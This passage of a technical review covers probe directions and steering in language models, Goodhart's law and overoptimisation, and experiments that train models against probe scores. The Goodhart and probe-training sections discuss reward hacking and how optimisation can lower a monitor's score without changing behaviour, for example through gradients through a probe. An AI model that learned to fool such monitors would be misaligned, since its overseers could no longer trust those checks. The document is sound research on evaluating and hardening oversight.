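The best probe worked almost as well as the difference of means on two of the models. This may be because of the labels. The model had abstained on between 68% and 92% of the "unknown" training examples, so the direction largely marked abstention itself. Steering still didn't supply missing answers. On questions that the model had first answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further samples, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model.

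Bajwa and Poesio had mixed results when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their probe directions for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 replies per setting from 1 to 10. On prompts like the training data, steering with the difference of means for high stakes raised the average rating from 4.08 without steering to 7.54 at a strength of 2, and lowered it to 2.46 at −2. The logistic-regression direction reached only about 5.3, although logistic regression had been the better detector on unfamiliar data.

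On unfamiliar conversations, steering with the same difference of means raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38 and made the replies less coherent. The effect appeared stronger when Bajwa and Poesio asked the model whether a low-stakes conversation was high-stakes. Steering shifted its yes-or-no probabilities by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, so it changed how the model classified a conversation much more than what it wrote. The ratings for deception also changed little on unfamiliar data, by at most 1.4 points.

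The effect was largest for sycophancy, but it was also the least usable. At a strength of 1, the difference of means raised the rating from about 1 to above 9 on both familiar and unfamiliar data, while coherence fell to 2.88 and 4.17, respectively. Bajwa and Poesio did not check the ratings against human judgments.

The best layer for detecting a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. For high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 20 for detection but layers 6 to 10 for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a layer's activations align with the matrix that turns the final activation into word predictions. Across five models, this alignment correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering them had no effect. The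 study measured changes in the probability of a single target word, so the result may not hold for behaviour that develops over a whole reply.

Steering can also work when a simple decoder fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found vectors that made a model perform a task even though the model's own output matrix could not decode the relevant information from the activations. In five of ten such cases, a small neural network could decode it. Failing to find a signal with one simple decoder is therefore weak evidence that steering will fail.

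### Adding the direction

The simplest causal check is to add a multiple of the direction to the activations, sample new outputs and measure how often the behaviour occurs. A change shows that pushing along the direction can affect the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. In the two-feature example, a large enough push along the best probe would cause refusals, even though the probe gives almost all its weight to the wrong feature. To be convincing, the effect should therefore appear at moderate strengths, grow as the push gets stronger and reverse when the push is reversed, and the text should stay coherent.

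The outcome has to be the sampled behaviour, because adding a probe's own direction always raises its score. At the layer where the push is made,

$$w^{\top}(h + \alpha w) = w^{\top}h + \alpha\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

*RAPTOR* (2026) set the steering strength at each layer to push the probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and nearly always succeeded. The paper notes that hitting these targets doesn't guarantee good outputs, and uses a separate blinded judge to rate the generated text.

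### Removing the direction

Removing a direction $w$ of length 1 means subtracting each activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (w^{\top}h)\,w$$

If removing the component makes the behaviour much rarer while the model otherwise works normally, the behaviour probably depended on that component. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passed both this check and the first. Setting the component to zero can itself disturb the model if the component's usual value is far from zero, so a gentler test replaces it with its average over many prompts.

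In the two-feature example, removing the best probe direction leaves 96% of the gap in the causal feature, so the model would refuse almost as before. A new probe fitted to what remains would have an AUC of 0.75. Removing the difference-of-means direction eliminates the gap in both features.

The main objection to this check is that other components may compensate for the missing one. Suppose one attention head writes the signal that causes refusal, and a later head writes the same signal whenever it is missing. Removing the first head's signal would leave the refusal rate unchanged, even though that signal normally causes every refusal. The model may also hold the same information along a second direction or at other tokens. So the model may use a direction even if removing it leaves the refusal rate unchanged.

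A tester can reduce this problem by removing the direction at every layer and token, so that later layers cannot restore it in the same form. The tester can then fit a new probe to the altered activations to check whether the information survives elsewhere. Removing more directions makes it harder for the model to compensate, but is also more likely to damage the model generally, so the tester should measure unrelated abilities too.

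### Comparing with random directions

Any sufficiently large change to the activations can alter the output, so testers also add or remove random directions of the same size, at the same layers and tokens, as a control. For Miao and colleagues' refusal probe on Qwen3-8B, the probe's direction had no more effect than the random ones.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows that steering with a random direction can have a substantial effect. In an experiment on the open model OLMo, a random direction reduced the share of outputs labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. At the lower strength, adding the probe direction raised the share by 23.7 points relative to the random direction, and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8. Relative to no steering, those effects would have been about +17 and −24 points. The probe direction clearly has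 an effect in this experiment, but the measured size of that effect depends on whether the baseline is a random direction or no steering.

That study used only one random direction, so it couldn't measure how much the effects of random directions vary. With 19 random directions, a direction that is no better than random has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect. Giving all the directions the same length may not be enough either, because the same length can disturb a model more in some directions than in others. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at equal side effects deals with this, at least for unrelated text.

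Random directions are also an easy control to beat. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction. A harder control is to refit the probe on the same data with shuffled labels. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) used both controls when trying to reduce tool use in Llama-3.1-70B. Average tool use was 1.24 with the probe's direction and 1.76 with a shuffled-label direction of equal length. The probe's AUC was 1.000, however, and the paper concludes that in this model the direction separates the labelled classes better than it controls behaviour.

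The choice of control can change the conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection* measured how much of the direction separating correct from incorrect continuations lay within the space its perturbations covered. The share was 1.8%, which is above the 1.4% expected for a random direction but below the 2.3% average for directions obtained with shuffled labels. Only 8 of the 344 continuations were correct, so even the comparison with shuffled labels is uncertain.

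## Why optimisation breaks the link between score and behaviour

A score may predict refusal well in ordinary outputs but stop doing so once someone uses it to choose outputs or change the model. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

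*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its terms, the goal here is the intended change in the model's behaviour, and the proxy is the probe score used to measure it.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example with a refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the score also selects for its errors | The reply with the lowest score owes part of its low score to chance |
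| Extremal | The usual relationship doesn't hold at extreme scores | A string of random characters scores very low but answers nothing |
| Causal | An intervention changes the score without going through the behaviour | A model trained never to say "sorry" refuses in other words |
| Adversarial | People with a different goal act on the score | Anyone who gains from a good score has a reason to produce one without the behaviour it stands for |

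### Selecting on a noisy score

A developer might sample 100 replies to a prompt and keep the one with the lowest refusal score. Here the score's sign is reversed so that higher is better, and the target is how fully a reply answers the request. If the score and the target are normally distributed over replies to the same prompt, with a correlation of 0.8, the chosen reply is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 above the mean on the target.

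| Replies sampled | Score of the chosen reply | Target of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 |

The score overstates the target by more as the number of replies grows, but the target keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for a score $\hat{X}$ that equals the target $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$:

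$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction of the extra score that is real improvement equals the squared correlation, which is 0.64 here. The other 36% is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact proxy has this problem.

Using a probe to choose among responses to the same prompt helps only if its score correlates with behaviour within that prompt. Bulut's probe for correct solutions had an AUC of 0.849 pooled across problems but ranked attempts at the same problem no better than chance, so choosing among those attempts with it would not improve accuracy on average.

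Selection also makes the score worse at ranking the replies that remain. If the score's variance after selection is $\sigma^2$, starting from 1, the correlation among the selected replies is

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\rho^2\sigma^2 + 1 - \rho^2}}.$$

Keeping only the top 10% by score reduces the score's variance $\sigma^2$ to 0.17, while the part of the target that the score can't predict varies as much as before. The correlation between score and target therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.48. It is 0.38 in the top 1% and 0.33 in the top 0.1%.

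Selecting replies by score also lowers the score's AUC. Suppose a reply counts as a full answer if its target value is in the top 10% of all replies. The score then has an AUC of about 0.92 over all replies, but only about 0.70 among the top 10% by score. A monitor that uses this score on replies already filtered by it will therefore do much worse than in its original test.

Selecting replies by score doesn't by itself make a calibrated prediction wrong. In the normal model, a reply with a score of 2.5 has an expected target of 2.0 whether or not anyone selected it. Selection can make the prediction wrong when the tester calibrated the score over many prompts and then uses it to choose among replies to each one.

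Suppose half the prompts are borderline and half are easy, and the model refuses borderline prompts half the time and easy prompts never. Each reply gets one of two refusal scores. The lower score goes to 20% of replies to borderline prompts and 80% of replies to easy prompts, but within a prompt the score is unrelated to whether a reply is a refusal. Over all replies, 10% of those with the lower score and 40% of those with the higher score are refusals, so refusal probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 are perfectly calibrated. If we then sample 16 replies to each prompt and keep the one with the lowest score, nearly every reply we keep has a stated refusal probability of 0.1, but 25% of them are refusals, the same share as without selection.

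### Rare outputs and heavy tails

Under the normal model, more selection always helps. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between score and target is different at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A simple rule may fit the observed range but be inaccurate outside it, as when a linear probe approximates a curved relationship. The relationship itself may also change, for instance because the highest-scoring replies are of a type missing from the probe's training data.

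Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small numerical example with five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The score looks excellent in an ordinary test. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.93, and a test set of 200 outputs would contain about one example of output e, the worst error. Selecting the highest score among $n$ samples gives these averages:

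| Samples | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The highest-scoring of 100 outputs is worse than a single random output, even though the model is unchanged, because selecting by score makes the rare errors common among the chosen outputs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how this depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it. They then study the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top share of cases by $M$, as that share shrinks:

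| Goal | Error | Correlation | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls slowly towards zero | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Reaches zero | Levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to its original value |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

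The exponential case follows because, once an exponential error has passed a threshold, its expected excess over the threshold is the same however high the threshold is. When the required score is above what the goal could reach alone, a higher score therefore no longer indicates a higher goal value.

With a power-law error, the expected excess grows with the threshold. To reach a score of $m$, a case with goal $g$ needs an error of at least $m - g$. If the error's density falls as $x^{-\beta}$, the expected score of the cases that pass is

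$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M \ge m,\ G = g] = m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

Cases with a low goal value $g$ need larger errors to pass, and errors that large tend to overshoot the threshold by more. Among the cases that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to those with the lowest $g$.

Even then, if the error is independent of the goal, selection at worst leaves the average goal unchanged, because a higher goal never makes a case less likely to pass. Selection can lower the average, as it does in Wahi's example, only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the average goal falls without limit even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal.

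They also offer a rule of thumb that the selected share should be no smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. With a correlation of 0.9, this rules out keeping less than about half the cases. The rule is too strict in general. With normal errors, stricter selection always improves the goal. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the correlation turned negative only when selection reached around the top one in four million.

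*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the correlation among selected cases goes to zero while the goal keeps rising, whether or not the goal and the error are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart.

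They then study an exponential goal with a power-law error that tends to be largest when the goal is small. The goal's average value falls to its minimum as the required score rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. A tester who knew only the weight of the error's tail could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

The shape of a probe's score distribution is also little help. Converting raw scores to probabilities with a logistic function removes the long tail but keeps the replies in the same order, so selection still picks the same reply. The outcome depends on how the replies with extreme scores behave, and an ordinary test set contains few of them.

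*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't know the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal or, therefore, measure the error's tail. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. The argument is strongest for goals as broad as satisfying human preferences. For refusal, a tester can apply increasingly strong selection to replies and have a judge label the results. This shows whether the target is still improving at the strengths tested, but not what happens beyond them.

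### Following the score along a boundary

The target can also fall without any noise or unusual outputs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. An agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a convex shape with flat faces, and any reward is a linear function on that shape.

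In a two-dimensional version, let the score be $x$ and the target be $0.8x + 0.6y$. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and have equal variance, the score and target have a correlation of 0.8, as in the normal model above. Suppose the achievable combinations satisfy $3x + y \le 3$ and optimisation starts at the origin.

| Point $(x, y)$ | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
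| (1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| (2, −3) | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The optimiser first increases $x$ alone, which raises the target, until it reaches the boundary at (1, 0). Beyond that point, each unit of $x$ lowers $y$ by three units. The increase in $x$ adds 0.8 to the target and the decrease in $y$ subtracts 1.8, so the target falls while the score keeps rising, though more slowly.

Karwowski and colleagues tested optimisation in simulated environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. In 19.3% of their experiments, true reward eventually fell as they optimised a proxy for it. Drops were less likely when the angle between proxy and true reward was small. The percentage depends on the environments and reward pairs they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

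They also derived a rule for when to stop optimising. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, the optimiser should stop once the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its initial value. In the example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.8 and $\sin\theta$ is 0.6. The score rises by 1 per unit of distance before the boundary and by 0.32 along it. Because 0.32 is below 0.6, the optimiser stops at (1, 0), where the target peaks.

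The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The rule loses reward because it stops early enough to prevent a drop for every target within the angle. If the target had been $0.8x - 0.6y$, which is at the same angle to the score, continuing to (1.5, −1.5) would have raised the target from 0.8 to 2.1. Nobody can compute the boundary for a language model, so the geometry is more useful as an explanation than as a stopping rule.

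### Reward-model experiments

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments with reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a GPT-3-type model against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by taking whichever of $n$ replies the proxy scored highest.

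The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The curves fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. Each method has its own fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

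Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

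Normally distributed noise can't explain these curves, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy score. Heavier-tailed errors or another mechanism must have contributed. The experiments are also limited because the gold model is itself a learned approximation of human preferences. We can't infer much about small probes from the curves for small reward models, because a linear probe has few parameters of its own but uses features that a much larger model has learned.

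Later work shows that the true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. Wahi notes that a score that exceeds the true reward by the same amount for every output is badly calibrated but ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. According to Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues found in a 2025 analysis of selection that the true reward can follow four patterns: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

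KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the risks of optimisation methods. For best-of-$n$ it is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 replies and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement in the gold score. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores.

Distance doesn't determine the size of the error either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and the proxy overvalues only the second. A large shift towards the first output, with a KL divergence of 0.28, reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15, but a small shift towards the second, with a KL divergence of only 0.013, increases it to 0.40.

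A limit on KL divergence $D$ gives only a weak guarantee. If the score's error always lies within a range of width $W$, its average can change by at most $W\sqrt{D/2}$. With $W = 1$, this bound allows best-of-16 to change the average error by up to 0.96. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would require a KL divergence of no more than 0.02.

### Changing the cause or only the score

An intervention can break the causal connection between behaviour and score because it changes how the model produces its outputs, whereas selection only chooses among outputs the model already produces. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of causal Goodhart, and each has a counterpart for a refusal probe.

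- **Changing a shared cause.** Alarming words in a request may raise both the chance of refusal and the score. If a developer removes such words from every request, both may fall, but the remaining differences in score have other sources and may say little about refusal.
- **Changing an intermediate step.** A refusal may lead to a stock opening, which in turn raises the score. If training removes the opening, the score falls whether or not refusals do.
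- **Changing the score directly.** Subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction from the activations lowers the score by construction.

In the previous section's two-feature example, the accompanying feature would likewise stop predicting refusal if someone changed it separately from the causal feature.

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this type of failure can happen even when the relationship is known exactly. Someone who had measured the correlation between score and refusal perfectly would still break it by intervening at the wrong point.

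### Kinds of optimisation pressure

**Choosing among samples** is the most limited kind of optimisation pressure. Best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of any output by at most $n$. If a model produces a certain misleading reply once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. The model's weights and prompt stay the same, so the probe still reads activations from the model it was trained on. Regressional and extremal failures remain possible, and rarer errors matter more as $n$ grows.

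**Editing prompts** changes the model's activations, so an edit can affect both the model's behaviour and the score, and the two effects need not match. If the edited prompt becomes a standing instruction, any shortcut it contains affects every later reply. Wahi describes a production system in which an edited prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This case comes from Wahi's earlier work and involves a judge model rather than a probe, but a probe that responds to vocabulary could have the same weakness.

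A developer can easily spot some shortcuts by reading the edited prompt. But the length of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect, since one added line can change behaviour more than a page of examples.

**Moving activations** is the most direct way to change the score. Adding a linear probe's weight vector $w$ to an activation, as in steering, raises the score whether or not the reply changes, so only newly sampled outputs can show whether the behaviour has changed.

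**Updating weights without gradients through the probe** is what ordinary reinforcement learning does when the probe's score is the reward. Training treats the score as a fixed number attached to each sampled reply and makes high-scoring replies more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$, $s(y)$ is the reply's score, and $J$ is the average score. Unlike best-of-$n$, training has no fixed limit on how much more likely a reply can become, because each round samples from a model that earlier rounds have changed. A reply that was too rare to matter at first can eventually become the model's usual reply.

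If a probe reads activations from the model in training, the score for the same text can change as the weights change. Using a frozen copy of the original model prevents this, because only the text can then affect the score. But the model in training can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges.

**Updating weights with gradients through the probe** allows a much more direct change. The developer adds the score to the training loss and differentiates it with respect to the weights:

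$$\nabla_\theta s = \left(\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} w$$

The gradient now specifies how to move the activation $h_\theta$ along the probe's direction, and the loss can fall even if the replies don't change. The smallest movement that changes a linear score by $\Delta$ is along $w$ and has length $\Delta/\lVert w \rVert$. In the two-feature example, that movement closes the whole gap in score between refused and answered prompts but only 4% of the gap in the feature that causes refusal. The model could then refuse almost as often as before, with scores typical of prompts it answers. Training may not produce this result, because the weights constrain which activations can change, and other terms in the loss may favour a change in behaviour.

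## Experiments that used a probe as the target

Researchers have used probe scores as a reward, as a way to rank training examples, as a penalty in the loss and as a rule for choosing sentences, with very different results.

### Rewarding corrections with a probe

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own factual errors. The model wrote long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history, each containing about 64 checkable claims. Scoring the model's corrections with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while the researchers estimate that checking them with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000.

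Gemini labelled nearly five million claims from Gemma's answers and marked 23% of them as unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train two detection probes. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. Two reward probes then score what Gemma writes when told that a claim may be wrong. One estimates whether a correction supplies the right fact, and the other estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right claim. All four are small attention-based networks, not linear probes.

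The researchers chose the probes mainly by AUC, which was 0.94 for detecting unsupported claims. They then checked calibration, because the reward is based on the predicted probability itself, and if a probe scores one kind of reply too high, training will favour that kind. The reward probes also have to rank different replies to the same flagged claim. When the researchers sampled 256 replies per claim from the model before training, choosing by probe score resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than choosing by Gemma's own ratings.

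Each training step works as follows:

1. Gemma writes answers, and the detection probes flag claims with a score of at least 0.7.
2. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 follow-ups, each of which keeps, corrects or retracts the claim.
3. The original Gemma, with its weights frozen, reads each follow-up, and the reward probes score the activations.
4. Follow-ups that the original Gemma judges unreadable or too vague get a zero or negative reward, whatever their probe score.
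5. Reinforcement learning makes the follow-ups with higher rewards more likely.

Because the reward probes read a frozen model, Gemma can raise its reward only by writing different text.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by 58%. That figure describes the trained model working together with the detection probes. They interrupt the answer at each flagged claim, and the system inserts the best of 32 follow-ups before the model continues. The paper's results for three training runs give these averages:

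| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of original total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, answering alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| With follow-ups inserted into the answer | 9.6 | 35% |
| Not counting claims that a follow-up resolved | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model's unaided answers. This improvement is a side effect, because training rewarded the follow-ups, not the answers. The 35 points come from the model making fewer unsupported claims in the rest of an answer once the answer contains corrections of earlier claims. The last 13 points come from errors that stay in the text but that a follow-up corrects or withdraws.

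Much of the reduction doesn't require training. With the same detection probes and one follow-up inserted per flagged claim, the original model's total fell by about 31%. The trained model's fell by about 57% under the same conditions, so training on the probe rewards added roughly 25 percentage points.

Training also made the model more likely to change or withdraw correct claims that were wrongly flagged. The detection probes wrongly flag about one correct claim per answer. The original model kept 29% to 44% of these claims, but the trained model kept almost none. This happened because keeping a claim never earned a reward above zero, and the reward probes had been trained only on follow-ups to claims that really were unsupported. The 58% figure accounts for this by counting each correct claim that the model changed or withdrew as a new error.

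The researchers also had to stop the model from relying on retractions, which are easier than corrections. After 60 steps, it resolved about 53% of the errors the probes caught, but it supplied the right fact for only 3%. The reward included an adjustable penalty on retractions, meant to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40. By the end of training, with the best of 32 follow-ups, the model corrected 23% of the caught errors and properly retracted 32%.

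### Checks on what the model learned

A model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Without inserted follow-ups, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so this doesn't explain the first 10 points. Inserting follow-ups reduced the number to 59.1, but that 7% drop is too small to explain most of the fall in unsupported claims from 15.8 to 9.6. In 1,000 pairs of answers without inserted follow-ups, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little.

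Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They chose the best of 32 follow-ups using activations from either the original or the trained model, and resolved about 55% of the caught errors either way. This is weak evidence that the probes still rank follow-ups well. When the system inserted follow-ups into answers, choosing the best of 32 resolved only about two percentage points more errors than taking a single follow-up, so even a much worse probe might have passed the test. Computing the reward probes' AUC on the trained model's follow-ups would be more informative.

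The detection probes caught 61% of unsupported claims in the trained model's answers, compared with 62% before training. But training never rewarded the model for lowering the detection score, so the result doesn't show that a monitor keeps working once it becomes a target.

The evaluation has another weakness, which the paper partly acknowledges. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, using the same prompts. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of correction, the probes can learn to reward it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers audited the labels by hand, but a different grader would have been a stronger check.

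They also report that repeated insertions occasionally made answers degenerate. They say the frozen copy and the requirement for natural text made the desired behaviour easier to learn than evading the probes, but warn that further optimisation might change this. The main results include no run without these safeguards, so it is unclear how much either helped.

### Preference pairs and a penalty in the loss

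In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested two ways of training Gemma-3-1B against linear probes. They used a version without safety training because the chat-tuned version rarely gives toxic replies. The prompts asked the model to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, then labelled each reply for toxicity, and the probes learned to predict these labels from the model's average activation over the reply.

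The first method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz took the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred one, $y^+$, and the reply with the highest as the rejected one, $y^-$. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

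Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the first close to the second. The probe is used only before training, to choose which reply the model should prefer, and doesn't appear in the formula. The loss falls when the model makes $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$, so moving activations along the probe's direction doesn't in itself lower the loss.

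The second method trained the model to reproduce toxic comments while penalising a high probe score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $h$ is the average activation over the training text. The gradient passes through the frozen probe into the model's weights. Because the comments are fixed, training can reduce the penalty only by changing the activations they produce. Any effect on the replies the model later writes is indirect. The method is meant to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

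### Held-out and retrained probes

Wehner and Fritz checked the results with two further kinds of probe, held-out and retrained. They fitted the held-out probes on separate data before the optimisation and never used them as targets. They fitted the retrained probes to the model's activations after the optimisation.

A held-out probe can keep working when the target probe fails, because two probes for the same property may use different directions. Ten toxicity probes trained on different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. For unit-length weight vectors with this similarity, a step along one changes the other probe's score by a quarter as much as its own. If the held-out probe also fails, the activations have probably changed in more than the target's direction. A retrained probe tests whether toxicity is still linearly readable after training, even if its direction has changed.

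Both kinds of probe are still trained on labels from the same text classifier, so neither would reveal that the model had switched to a form of toxicity that the classifier misses.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, target probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs ranked by text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
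| DPO, pairs ranked by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, penalty from ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before DPO, 23% of replies were toxic. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ranking pairs with probes preserves detectability better than ranking them with a text classifier, and that retraining a probe restores high accuracy. They warn that the results are noisy. The experiment is too small to support either conclusion firmly, since it used a one-billion-parameter model, one random seed per condition and 100 test prompts.

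The difference between 0.14 and 0.11 is therefore 14 toxic replies against 11. If the replies are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +12 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which method reduced toxicity more. The interval for the larger fall, from 0.23 to 0.14, also includes zero. The comparison also favours the text classifier, because the same classifier ranked the training pairs and judged the results.

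The AUCs are uncertain too. If they come from the same 100 replies, the values of 0.866 and 0.938 depend on 11 and 14 toxic examples, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.08, which is larger than the difference itself. The remaining toxic replies may also be harder for any probe to separate from non-toxic ones, because training on the text classifier's rankings probably removes the replies it scores as clearly toxic and leaves more borderline ones.

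Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe rankings favours keeping the features that the probe uses. That explanation is doubtful, because in both versions the model learns only from pairs of texts, and the only information it receives about the probe is which reply was preferred.

The evidence on retraining is mixed. After DPO with the text classifier, the retrained probes had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.866 for the held-out probes. With enough data, a probe fitted to the new activations should do at least as well as an old one, so the retrained probes may have had too few toxic replies to learn from. In the runs with a penalty, the retrained probes did well, but the held-out probes had hardly declined, so there was little lost performance for retraining to recover.

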